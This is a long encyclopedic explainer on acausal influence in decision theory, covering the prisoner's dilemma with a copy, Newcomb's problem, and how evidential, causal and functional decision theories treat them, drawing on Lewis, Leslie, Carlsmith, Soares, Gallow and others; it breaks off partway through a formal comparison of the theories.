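# Acausal influence and cooperation between agents that cannot communicate

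## What does it mean to influence something without causing it?

Acausal influence is a disputed idea in decision theory, the study of how agents ought to choose. It is the influence a choice would have on an event it cannot cause, when both depend on the same or similar reasoning. The standard example is a person and an exact copy of that person, each alone in a sealed room. Nothing passes between the rooms, but the copy makes the same decision as the person. Some philosophers conclude that the person's decision makes a difference to what the copy does, while others think it only reveals what the copy does.

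If the influence is real, agents that cannot causally affect or signal to each other may still have reason to help each other (acausal cooperation). Agents with different goals might even serve each other's goals, each expecting the other to do the same (acausal trade). The debate grew out of two puzzles, the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem.

### The prisoner's dilemma, with a stranger and with a copy

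Ann and Ben start with 1 point each. Each can either cooperate, losing 1 point and giving the other player 2, or defect, which changes nothing. They choose once, in separate rooms, and each cares only about their own points.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann cooperates** | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann 0, Ben 3 |
| **Ann defects** | Ann 3, Ben 0 | Ann 1, Ben 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Ben defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives her 1 more point either way, and Ben's choice alone determines whether she gets the 2 points that his cooperation adds. Decision theorists say that defecting *dominates* cooperating. Ben can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

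Suppose Ben is replaced with an exact copy of Ann, who sees an identical room and reads identical instructions, and that Ann's thinking is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always lead to the same decision. This rules out the two cells of the table in which the players act differently, leaving only 2 points each or 1 point each. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, finds the dominance argument much less attractive in this case, since Ann is in effect choosing between a world where her way of thinking leads to cooperation and one where it leads to defection.

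The numbers in the table haven't changed, though. For any given act by the copy, Ann still does 1 point better by defecting. People disagree about whether she may hold the copy's act fixed while she considers changing her own.

Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning sometimes goes wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Paul Weirich describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as settled when studying makes it more likely. Dominance arguments are reliable only when the state of the world does not depend on the act. Ann's act does not cause her copy's act, but the two are certain to match, which raises the question of whether that counts as dependence.

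### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle that isolates this question, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A chooser faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the chooser would take that box alone.

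By dominance, the chooser should take both boxes, because the million is either already there or not, and in either case both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Nozick later illustrated this by imagining that the opaque box is transparent on the far side and that someone has been staring into it for a week.

The opposing argument starts from the predictor's record. Let *p* be the probability that the forecast is right, whichever choice the chooser makes. Then the average winnings to expect, given each choice, are:

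- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000, which comes to $1,001,000 − *p* × $1,000,000

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever *p* × $2,000,000 is more than $1,001,000, that is, whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, people who take one box can expect $900,000 and people who take both can expect $101,000.

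Nozick remarked that nearly everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people split almost evenly over which answer it is, with many thinking the other half "just being silly". Benford (2010), who had published papers with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb would have taken the one box because he saw no reason to fight a God-like being. Readers wrote in large numbers when the puzzle appeared in *Scientific American*. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner, 1974) gives Nozick's tally of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox: 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory. Professional philosophers more often favour taking both boxes. In a 2020 survey reported in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both and 31.2% chose one. In an earlier survey that Oesterheld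 cites, specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour both.

Many of the letter writers dismissed the dominance argument. They said that such arguments apply only if the probability of each state is the same whatever the chooser does, and that here it plainly isn't. Nozick had considered this rule but given it up because of the following case. A man knows that his father was one of two men. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a scholarly temperament. The man would somewhat rather go to graduate school than play professional baseball. But choosing graduate school would be a sign that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball to make an early death less likely.

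Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, because the man's choice is evidence about who his father was but has no effect on it. Nozick concluded that a statistical link between act and state is not enough to justify setting dominance aside, and that the act must influence the state. He also conceded that a clear case cannot simply settle an unclear one, since whatever makes the first clear may also make it different from the second. One possible difference is that the gene was there before the man began to reason and would be there however he reasoned, whereas the predictor succeeds by tracking how the chooser reasons.

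### Two ways to calculate what a choice is worth

Both camps can describe themselves as maximizing *expected utility*. A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. Writing A for the act, S for each possible state of the world and *u* for utility:

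EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × *u*(A and S)

The sum runs over all the states. Everything turns on the little word "if".

**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** judges an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that one performs it. The "if" becomes an ordinary conditional probability, P(S | A), which equals P(S and A) divided by P(A):

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × *u*(A and S)

This is essentially the formula that Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965, and Armendt starts from it when discussing the causal alternative. Jeffrey's formula uses all the evidence that an act provides, including evidence about things the act cannot causally affect.

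**Causal decision theory (CDT)** judges an act by what it would cause. Robert Stalnaker suggested the best-known version in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. They replaced the conditional probability with the probability of a statement about what *would* happen:

EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × *u*(A and S)

Here "A > S" means "if the agent were to do A, S would be the case". When the agent has no causal power over S, the probability of A > S equals the probability of S for every act under consideration. Lewis later offered a formula without such conditionals. It averages over hypotheses about how what the agent cares about depends causally on the agent's acts, and it leads to the same choice in Newcomb's problem.

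In the table below, the predictor is right 90% of the time and the near-copy matches Ann 90% of the time. In the causal calculation, *q* is the fixed probability that the opaque box is full or that the near-copy cooperates.

| Act | Value under EDT | Value under CDT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $900,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $101,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Cooperate with a near-copy | 1.8 points | 2*q* points |
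| Defect against a near-copy | 1.2 points | 2*q* + 1 points |

The evidential column favours one box and cooperation. The causal column favours both boxes and defection whatever *q* is, because the same *q* appears in both lines and cancels out. Raising the match from 90% to 100% would widen the gap in the evidential column and leave the causal one as it is. (EDT is not the only rival to CDT here. Functional decision theory and the updateless theories also recommend one box, for reasons of their own.)

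*Why Ain'cha Rich?* (Lewis 1981) takes its title from the one-boxers' taunt that if taking both boxes is so rational, two-boxers should be rich. Two-boxers accept that they will end up poorer. Nozick corrected the many correspondents who took the dominance argument for an attempt to outwit the predictor, explaining that its proponents fully expect to leave with $1,000. Their answer to the taunt, as Weirich reports it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. The predictor gives better options to people who will choose badly, and each of those people would still have been $1,000 richer by taking both boxes. On this view, the taunt compares people whose boxes have different contents, while each chooser faces only one pair of boxes. Whether the comparison is unfair depends on whether the contents count as part of the situation or as something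 the chooser brings about, which is the original dispute.

### Lewis: the two puzzles are one

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that people face Newcomb's problem all the time, even without a supernatural predictor. He began with a prisoners' dilemma that uses Newcomb's payoffs. Each prisoner may take $1,000 from a transparent box, which Lewis called "ratting", or leave it there. A prisoner who leaves it gains nothing, but his partner receives $1,000,000. Each prisoner can therefore be sure of a thousand by taking it. He also gets a million if and only if his partner leaves the thousand, and nothing he does now can affect whether that happens.

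In Newcomb's problem there is also a thousand for the taking and a million beyond the chooser's causal reach. The one difference is that the million depends on a prediction that the chooser will leave the thousand. Lewis closed this gap by stripping away what he regarded as scenery:

1. The prediction need not come first. Its early date matters only because it guarantees that the choice cannot affect it, and a simultaneous or later prediction would do as well if the choice could not affect that either.
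2. Nobody need make a prediction at all. It is enough that the million depends on some process from which one *could* predict the choice.
3. The best process of that kind is simulation: build a replica of the chooser, put it in the same predicament and see what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, and it can be a rather poor likeness.
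4. The replica nearest to hand is another person in the same predicament, such as one's fellow prisoner.

The last step changes the condition for getting the million from the replica leaving its thousand to the partner leaving his, which makes the problem a prisoner's dilemma.

A poor likeness is enough when the reliability that Newcomb's problem requires is low, but that requirement depends on the payoffs. Lewis put the threshold at (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With *r* at 0.001, this gives the 50.05% worked out above. In Ann and Ben's game, the sure gain from defecting is half the size of the gift, so *r* is 0.5 and the threshold is 75%. Lewis accepted that below the threshold the theories agree that everyone should defect. Some philosophers have resisted fully identifying the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's problem, because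 a prisoner seldom knows as much about his partner's likeness to him as Newcomb's chooser knows about the predictor. This limits how many real prisoner's dilemmas fit the argument, but it doesn't affect the case of the copy, where the likeness is stipulated.

Lewis concluded that a person should answer both puzzles the same way. Those who leave the thousand because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a partner who thinks as they do. Lewis himself took the thousand in both, "no matter how much alike the two partners may be". His argument makes the prisoner's dilemma as hard as Newcomb's problem but does not establish which answer is right.

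### Evidence, control and trade

Discussions of acausal influence often run together three claims of very different strength.

The weakest is that Ann's choice is **evidence** about what her copy will choose. Hardly anyone denies this. Even a causal decision theorist who has just taken both boxes will bet that the opaque one is empty. Stalnaker (1980) wrote in his published letter to Lewis that a different choice would have changed "only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

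The claim about **control** is that Ann's choice settles what her copy does, in a sense that matters to what she should do. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, defended it with a story about a perfectly symmetric, deterministic universe. A man meets his mirror-image double, who moves exactly as he does. If he wants a bird killed in the other half of the universe, he need only throw a stone at a bird in his own. Leslie granted that the man does not cause the second bird's death, since the double's hand throws the second stone. But he denied that the man merely acquires evidence of it. The man can *ensure* it, because if he were to throw, his double would throw too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and held that it is just as good as causing for getting things done. (Joe Carlsmith, in *Can you control the past?* (2021), makes a similar case with software twins.)

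Leslie challenged the dominance argument by asking his readers to replace the double with an actor who watches a prisoner and tries to copy whatever he does. The actor occasionally slips, so all four outcomes in the payoff table remain possible, and confessing still looks better by the same small amount whatever the actor does. Yet nobody should confess, because the actor will almost certainly confess too. The example shows that a payoff table alone never justifies a dominance argument, but not that the argument fails against a double. A causal decision theorist can reply that the table is misleading here because the prisoner's behaviour causally affects the actor's. To get further, Leslie needs his premise that guaranteeing an outcome is as good as causing it, which Lewis would reject. They disagree about whether it is true that "if Ann were to cooperate, her copy would too". Leslie accepts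 this. On the causal reading, we imagine Ann acting differently while her copy's act stays the same.

No experiment will settle the matter. Suppose Ann cooperates with her copy and wins 2 points. As Oesterheld notes of such games, causal decision theorists will answer that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that she could have had 3. An agent can also cooperate with a copy without believing that it controls the copy's choice. A follower of EDT can cooperate because doing so is evidence for the good outcome, and can drop talk of control or keep it as a figure of speech.

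The much stronger claim about trade is that agents who have never met and want different things could each serve the other's goals because of such links. The argument from likeness is fairly old. Lawrence Davis made it about the prisoner's dilemma in 1977, Douglas Hofstadter named it superrationality in 1983, and Gary Drescher built on it in his 2006 book *Good and Real* under the name "subjunctive reciprocity". "Acausal" simply means "not causal", and its first use in this debate is hard to date. The phrase "acausal trade" spread through LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, whose wiki had an article on it by Joshua Fox and others in March 2012, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Acausal trade*.

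Writers use the term "acausal trade" loosely. Stuart Armstrong's post *Acausal Trade* describes it as reaching a deal without causal interaction and gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma against one's own copy. A copy is the easiest kind of partner, because Ann knows that it exists, what it wants and that it reasons as she does. Oesterheld distinguishes cooperation through similarity from what writers usually mean by acausal trade, in which the two agents may be unlike but each has a model of the other, perhaps its source code, and cooperates only if the model shows the other cooperating. More broadly, the term covers any acausal cooperation between agents with different goals, whichever of these links they rely on. On either usage, a trader has to work out that a suitable partner probably exists, what that partner would value, and why the partner's help should depend on the trader's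 own. Someone could be certain that Ann controls her copy and still doubt that anyone could meet those conditions with a stranger.

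## Can you control events in the past or far away?

The claim that Ann controls what her copy does, rather than merely learning about it, needs an argument. Leslie's argument required a mirror-image universe, but the one in philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay on controlling the past requires only software, which people can copy exactly.

### Writing on a distant whiteboard

Carlsmith imagines a deterministic AI system that wants money for itself and doesn't care about its copies. The authorities make a perfect copy, move it far away, and show both the same simulated room, which contains a whiteboard and some markers. Each must either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand dollars for itself. The two are so far apart that light from one cannot reach the other before both have chosen.

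Suppose the agent wants some particular words to appear on the other whiteboard. It can simply write them on its own. If someone offers it ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, it will fail, because any trick it thinks of will occur to the copy at the same moment. Carlsmith does not number his steps, but his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The two programs are identical and deterministic, and they receive identical inputs. Barring a malfunction, they do the same thing.
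2. The agent is free to write what it likes and to press either button, even though its code and inputs already settle what it will do.
3. So whatever the agent freely does, the copy does too.
4. If an agent is free to do either of two things, and a distant event is bound to go whichever way the agent goes, then the agent controls that event in the sense that matters for choosing.
5. The agent cannot cause anything in the copy's room.
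6. So the agent controls something that it cannot cause.
7. CDT takes no account of this control. It holds the copy's act fixed while the agent's own act varies, and so it recommends taking the thousand, which leaves each program with a thousand instead of a million. CDT is therefore wrong.

The programs match by construction. The claim about freedom is *compatibilism*, the view that an act can be free even if earlier events and the laws of nature determine it. The argument depends mostly on step 4, which is close to Leslie's premise that ensuring an event is as good as causing it.

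The same reasoning applies to the past. Suppose the authorities make the copy on Monday and both programs choose on Friday. On Monday there is already a fact about which button the Monday program would press if given Friday's inputs, and the agent on Friday is that same program, partway through its run. Carlsmith argues that the agent is free, so in some sense it chooses the past. The agent can check this afterwards by finding a backup from Monday that it could never have tampered with, running it on Friday's inputs, and watching it press the same button. People who deny free will use this kind of set-up to argue instead that nobody is free, since a free agent would have to be able to choose the past.

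Carlsmith uses "control" to mean deciding what will always have been true, not changing it. Nobody can turn Monday's milk into juice on Friday. Carlsmith adds that people in a deterministic world have no more power than this over the future, because the past has already fixed it, yet they still make decisions about it.

Carlsmith also has an argument that does not depend on the word "control". Suppose the agent starts out 99% sure that the copy will defect. Under CDT, cooperating is then worth $10,000, for a 1% chance of a million, and defecting is worth $11,000. But agents who cooperate with an exact copy get a million every time. Carlsmith thinks it silly to choose by averages that the agent has no reason to expect. A causal decision theorist can answer that the $10,000 is a score for the act against a copy whose behaviour is already settled, not a forecast of what cooperators receive.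 Step 4 was supposed to establish whether to score acts that way.

### Imperfect copies and ways out

Small copying errors would probably ruin the whiteboard trick, and giving the twins different-colored hats might too. The twins might still nearly always press the same button, and Carlsmith thinks the agent should give that link whatever weight it deserves. A bigger problem is a light, seen by only one twin, that signals the other has already chosen. Some people who see such a light start to think they may as well defect. Whether the twins' choices stay linked then depends on how those particular minds work.

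Carlsmith admits that the feeling of control fades as the match gets looser. He uses a test from Gary Drescher, in which a chooser practises Newcomb's problem with toy money. The chooser can feint towards one box and then grab both, or let the number of letters in a sentence decide. If the predictor is still right every time, the chooser will soon feel able to fill the box at will. Cases in which a gene or a lesion produces both a choice and a disease do badly on this test. Someone who abstained in every practice life would have to be born without the lesion every time, however common it is in the population. Most realistic twins would fail the test too, because two slightly different people experimenting with toy money would soon start to choose differently. Carlsmith says that they should still cooperate if their choices match when real money is at stake. But the whiteboard example no longer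 supports his case here, which rests on ordinary evidence about what the other twin will do.

Some writers, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, have looked for a way to take the million in Newcomb's problem without giving up CDT. If the predictor works by simulating the chooser, the chooser cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. With even odds of being the simulation, taking one box has a 50% chance of causing the original to get a million, which easily outweighs a 50% chance of an extra thousand. Carlsmith replies that this works only if the simulation cares what happens to the original. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, each twin wants money only for itself and does better by defecting whatever the other does, so not knowing which twin it is makes no difference. Calling the twins one person does not help CDT either, unless that person cares about both bank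 balances. Some twins also know which one they are, because they wear different hats or even have different goals. Carlsmith thinks that they too should cooperate if the link between their choices is strong enough and there is enough to gain.

He is much less sure what should replace CDT. He leans weakly towards EDT, because it values each act by the outcome the agent should expect from it, and he thinks philosophers dismiss it too quickly. But he finds one case close to decisive against EDT, in which it recommends paying an extortionist only because paying would be good news. He also worries that changing EDT to avoid other counterexamples may make it defect against twins after all.

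Another option is to follow the policy one would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Before the copying, even a causal decision theorist would want to bind both future programs to cooperate. An agent that acts on such policies will cooperate with its twin without believing that it controls anything far away. Carlsmith sees two difficulties. Such an agent will sometimes hand over money when it knows it will get nothing in return. It is also unclear whose earlier point of view should count, since the agent's own childhood beliefs are a poor guide and it is hard to work out what an imaginary mind that has forgotten basic facts about logic would choose. He does not think the twins need this approach, because his argument for cooperating works as well after the copying as before it.

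### Was there only ever one possible outcome?

Carlsmith says that the twins can either both cooperate or both defect. One reader of the essay objected that if the program is deterministic and its inputs are given, only one outcome is consistent with the code that the authorities copied. Suppose that both twins in fact defected. The "if" clause of "if you had cooperated, your twin would have cooperated" then contradicts the description of the case, and anything follows from a contradiction. One can prove just as well that the twin would still have defected.

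If this objection were right, it would rule out much more than acausal influence. A row of dominoes is as deterministic as any program, yet people can say which of them would have fallen if someone had arranged them differently. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, calls this kind of reasoning a genuine skill and sees no sign that it fails in deterministic scenarios. The objection does show that nobody can imagine the agent acting differently without giving up some fact about the case. If we imagine a fault in one room only, the copy still defects, but if we imagine different code in both rooms, it cooperates. Neither picture is the obvious default, and CDT and its rivals disagree about which one an agent should use.

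Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on decision theory, uses the contradiction in notes he wrote to Carlsmith about the essay. In his example, someone offers you a cookie or a bonk on the head and tells you that you will choose the bonk. Taking the cookie would make that prediction false, so before you decide, you need to know what happens if you falsify it. Soares thinks a causal decision theorist makes a similar mistake when she imagines defecting while her exact twin cooperates. That combination cannot occur, so he thinks it doesn't belong in the payoff table.

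Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, discusses a very similar case and reaches a different verdict. An oracle who can see the future announces that you will take $1 when you could have had $100. Gallow advises taking the $100. He argues that knowing what you will do does not make it inevitable, and that if you had taken the $100, the oracle would either have said something else or been wrong. Gallow allows the oracle to be wrong, whereas Carlsmith stipulates that the twins always make the same choice. This stipulation makes Carlsmith's example vivid, but it also excludes the possibility that the twins choose differently, which a causal decision theorist wants to consider.

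### Managing the news

Lewis accused followers of EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news". On his view, taking one box to get good news about its contents is like leaving a letter unopened to avoid bad news, because neither changes what is inside.

In an example from Gallow, you may take the left box or the right box, and both contain the same amount. If a perfectly reliable predictor foresaw that you would go left, each box holds $100. If it foresaw that you would go right, each holds $10. EDT values the left box at $90 more than the right one, so a follower of EDT would pay up to $90 to take it. If you could see inside the boxes while a friend did this, you would see your friend pay for the left box when the right one offered the same amount for free, whether that was $100 or $10. Gallow admits that going left is the intuitive choice. He thinks the intuition comes from mistaking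 control over what you have reason to *believe* about the boxes for control over what is in them.

The same test counts against cooperating with a copy. A friend who could see what the copy chose would want Ann to defect either way. Carlsmith describes a similar friend in his discussion of Newcomb's problem and admits that he finds the argument appealing.

Carlsmith replies first by asking when an agent can manage the news at all. Someone who is 70% sure that their candidate lost yesterday's election can't improve matters by writing a victory headline on the newspaper, because a rational person who did that would still be 70% sure of the loss. Working hard in order to hear news of a promotion, however, is sensible. So an agent usually can't manage news that it can't influence, because its rational expectations about that news rarely change with its choice. Carlsmith also questions why managing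 the news is supposed to be futile. If it is futile because the news is already fixed, then in a deterministic world managing news about the future is futile too. Yet someone who hopes to live in a universe where they eat a sandwich today should still make one.

This shows that an event can be settled in advance and still be up to the agent, but Gallow would agree. He describes a pauper who is about to go into battle, with a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it. An oracle tells the pauper that he will survive. Gallow says it would be a fatalistic illusion for the pauper to conclude that he needn't spend his savings on armour, because if he buys it and lives, the armour probably saved him. So a causal decision theorist can reject fatalism and still see a difference between the armour, which keeps people alive, and the choice of the left box, which doesn't affect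 the money. Carlsmith's sandwich is like the armour, but he still has to show that the twin case is too.

Step 4 of his argument also seems to count a lot of things as control. In another of Gallow's cases, one of two wrapped Christmas presents contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. One present is yours and the other is your sister's. You have a sticker to put on either, and an oracle reveals that the present you put it on will turn out to contain the toy. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock has proposed a theory on which you should put the sticker on your own present. Gallow thinks you have no reason to, because the sticker doesn't affect what is inside. Given what the oracle has said, step 4 implies that you control which present got the toy. Some people will accept that, but others will take it as a reason to think that a perfect match is not enough for control.

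### Who is doing the controlling?

Soares agrees with Carlsmith that exact twins should cooperate, but he thinks the case seems magical because Carlsmith frames it badly. Carlsmith uses "you" to mean one physical machine, and then finds it remarkable that this machine can control another one light-years away. Soares argues that if two machines run the same mind and have seen the same things, there is no further fact about which of them is you. In his view, you are both, so when you write on a whiteboard, you write on it in two places. The copies become separate people only when they see different things.

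Soares then separates a whole mind from the part of it that makes a given decision. The twins would have to share almost everything to draw the same picture on two whiteboards, but to make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma they need only share the reasoning that settles the choice. Soares says this reasoning is much smaller than a mind and turns up in many more places. A predictor that has worked through the reasoning behind your choice might know that you will take one box without knowing what you will draw. Soares concludes that he does not personally control the past, but that his decision procedure controls what happens after each time someone runs it, and some of those times are in his past.

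Carlsmith was only partly persuaded. He identifies with his whole self, so if a squid-like alien ten light-years away ran his decision procedure, he would still feel that he was controlling something else very far away. He also suggested that people might control the output of their own algorithms. Soares replied that, for him, the algorithm is in control, because he settled long ago how to make such choices and cannot make two-boxing come out better by trying. He granted that someone still undecided about Newcomb's problem brings much more of their personality to it, and that for them the distinction hardly matters.

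The notes also describe a way to handle imperfect matches. We can treat the near-copy that matches Ann 90% of the time as an exact copy with probability 80% and a coin toss with probability 20%, since the coin will match her half the time. If it is an exact copy, she gains 1 point by cooperating, because she gets 2 instead of 1. If it is a coin toss, she gains 1 point by defecting. Weighting these by 80% and 20% puts cooperation 0.6 points ahead, which is the margin EDT gives. Carlsmith doubted that every problem can be split up this way, and Soares conceded that some can't, though he thinks most simple ones can. Where the method works, people who defect against near-copies have to argue that Ann should defect even against a perfect copy, rather than just point out that real copies are never perfect.

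### Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

Academic philosophers have debated the same question using bets instead of twins. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, devised the main cases. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* presents one of them with the payoffs below. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that Ann will not raise her arm. Ann is certain that determinism is true.

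| | P is true | P is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann raises her arm** | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| **Ann leaves it down** | wins $1 | loses $10 |

CDT recommends raising the arm, because doing so is $9 better in either column and Ann has no causal influence on yesterday or on the laws. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she leaves it down, P is true and she wins $1. As in the twin prisoner's dilemma, two of the four cells cannot occur. Ahmed and Kment both say that she should leave her arm down, since raising it is like betting that she won't raise it.

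Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, thinks that the wording misleads people. On a natural reading, P means little more than that Ann won't raise her arm and that this won't be a matter of chance. She can then make P false by raising her arm, so P is within her control, and CDT also recommends leaving her arm down. The same is true if the person offering the bet settles it by watching her arm. For a real conflict, P must describe the state of the world long ago, say 10,000 years back, without mentioning what Ann does, and the payout must depend on that state. This version seems to Schwarz just like Newcomb's problem, with the ancient state of the world as the prediction. Insofar as he has an intuition about it, he would raise the arm.

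He takes Ahmed's case about the laws of nature more seriously. Alice has strong evidence that a certain deterministic theory, L, is true. She must either affirm or deny L, and she cares only about speaking the truth. Surely she should affirm it. Yet CDT recommends denying it, if we assume that the past would have been the same whatever she did. Suppose that she would speak truly by affirming L. Then L and the past together guarantee that she affirms it, so if she had denied it with the same past, L would have been false and her denial true. So whenever affirming L would be speaking truly, denying it would be too, and denying it is also the better choice if L is false anyway.

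Dorr rejects the assumption about the past. If determinism is true, then had Alice acted differently, either the past would have been different or something would have broken the laws. Lewis accepted the second option and held that a tiny miracle, probably inside the agent's head, would have occurred shortly before the act. Dorr thinks instead that the laws would have held and the past would have differed all the way back, though only microscopically until just before the act. Our best deterministic theories allow this. A universe that starts close enough to the real one will stay close to it for as long as we like, and because tiny differences tend to grow quickly, a universe that has barely diverged can still produce a different act a moment later. Tomkow and Vihvelin also hold that, under determinism, any difference now would mean some difference at every moment of the past.

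Dorr illustrates a problem with the miracles by imagining Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a true, deterministic law. On Lewis's view, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false, and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake. Someone in Frank's position who believed in a fixed past could never properly regret anything, because acting differently would always have made his life's work a mistake.

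Dorr thinks the past depends on what people do now, but he doesn't concede Carlsmith's point. He denies that this dependence is backwards causation, and he still favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The differences he allows in the past are too small to empty a box, and they may also be too small to affect a twin. If Ann's program had cooperated, with the laws intact and history almost unchanged, the most likely explanation may be a stray fault in her own computer, in which case the copy would still have defected. Carlsmith excludes malfunctions from his story, but that doesn't settle whether we should also exclude them when we ask what would have happened if she had acted differently.

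Schwarz prefers this version of CDT to EDT, but he thinks it leaves something out. Suppose Ann leaves her arm down and the ancient past turns out as she hoped. Her act is not why it turned out that way, and nobody could praise her for bringing it about, so it is hard to see why that past should give her a reason to act. He tentatively concludes that it makes no clear sense in these cases to suppose that the agent acts differently, so there is no fact about what Ann or Alice ought to do. Kment raises a different problem. If we rewrite Ann's bet so that it concerns yesterday as it actually was, combined with whatever the laws would have been, a theory that holds the laws fixed once again recommends that she raise her arm.

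Kment's own proposal is a mixture of CDT and EDT. He says that an agent should hold fixed every fact that its decision does not causally affect, and should assess each act on the assumption that those facts leave the act possible. If Ann is sure that they settle what she does, this amounts to following EDT. If she is sure that they don't, it amounts to following CDT. In between, the value of an act A is a weighted average:

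U(A) = *w* × (value of A under EDT) + (1 − *w*) × (value of A under CDT)

Here *w* is the probability that facts Ann can't influence settle her choice, given that they leave A possible. Against a near-copy that matches her 90% of the time, cooperation comes out 0.6 points ahead under EDT and defection 1 point ahead under CDT, so cooperating is better only if *w* is above 62.5%. If Ann thinks she is equally likely to cooperate or defect, she needs to be about 77% sure that the past determines her choice for *w* to pass that threshold.

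This handles Ahmed's bet on the past, and usually the bet on the laws, but it has an odd consequence, which Kment discusses. Suppose a predictor is right 99% of the time and the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. A chooser who is certain that the past makes one of her options 99.99% likely, without guaranteeing it, should take both boxes, for an expected $501,000 rather than $500,000. If she becomes certain that the past guarantees her choice, she should take one box, for an expected $990,000 rather than $11,000. Kment accepts this jump, arguing that the relevant probabilities, which are conditional on an act's being possible, also jump. Soares holds that replacing certainty with near-certainty should never make such a difference. Accepting the jump also means that the twins should cooperate if they know that their hardware is perfectly deterministic, but defect if they know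 that it has a one-in-a-billion chance of a random error.

### What depends on the word "control"

Soares asked Carlsmith to imagine the two of them playing a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if both hunt stag but a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Each would notice what game it was, do the same small calculation and hunt stag. Soares would say that the same calculation controls both players, not that either controls the other, and that their choices would soon differ if they also had to draw identical funny pictures. Carlsmith could imagine calling it control, but he thought they would quickly end up debating the best way to talk, since both of them would hunt stag and cooperate with a twin. He is similarly relaxed about the word "rational". He says that two-boxing is rational in one sense and one-boxing in another, and he is interested in which to do.

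The dispute with CDT is different, because the two sides act differently. They disagree about whether Ann's copy would still have defected if she had cooperated, and renaming the relation between Ann and her copy will not settle that. The choice of words also affects how far people tend to stretch the idea. Carlsmith imagines a voter on an isolated island who votes to raise turnout elsewhere, and someone who is kind today in the hope that prison guards in the First World War were kinder. If we talk of control, we are more likely to treat any faint resemblance between people as a way to influence them, whereas if we talk as Soares does, we are more likely to ask which calculation the voter is supposed to share with other voters, or the kind person with the guards. Carlsmith suspects that they may not share much, since the more a vote depends on unusual decision theory, the less it has in common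 with votes cast for ordinary reasons. He also expects that any attempt to influence distant civilisations in this way, with our present understanding, would look badly misguided in hindsight, even if the theory behind it is right.

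## Which decision theories accept this influence, and where do they disagree?

Soares's view that a shared calculation controls both twins comes from functional decision theory (FDT), which he and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed and set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under FDT, an agent should choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. FDT therefore allows for acausal influence, but only when the agents are linked through their reasoning. EDT also recommends cooperating with a twin, but does not specify whether the link is influence or mere evidence.

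### What changes and what stays fixed

To compare two acts, Ann has to imagine a world for each. The theories disagree about what, besides her act, should differ between those worlds.

- Under EDT, everything correlated with the act changes too, whatever the reason for the correlation.
- Under CDT, only the act's effects change, so her copy's choice stays fixed.
- Under FDT, she changes the output of her decision procedure and whatever depends on that output. This includes her copy's choice and the forecast of anyone who has modelled her reasoning. Everything else stays fixed.

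Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that FDT tracks *subjunctive dependence*. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are both working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure what the other shows, because both are computing the same function. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and if one had been green, the other would still be pink. FDT treats a twin's choice as linked to the agent's own in the same way as the calculators' answers, but it does not count a mere correlation, such as their matching colour, as subjunctive dependence.

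The formal version borrows a method from Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematics of causation. The agent draws a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. It then sets one variable by hand, ignoring whatever normally determines it, and recomputes everything downstream. Pearl writes this operation as "do". With V for the value of the outcome and *x* for what the agent has observed, each theory picks the act *a* with the highest expected value:

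- EDT: E(V | act = *a*, observation = *x*)
- CDT: E(V | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*)
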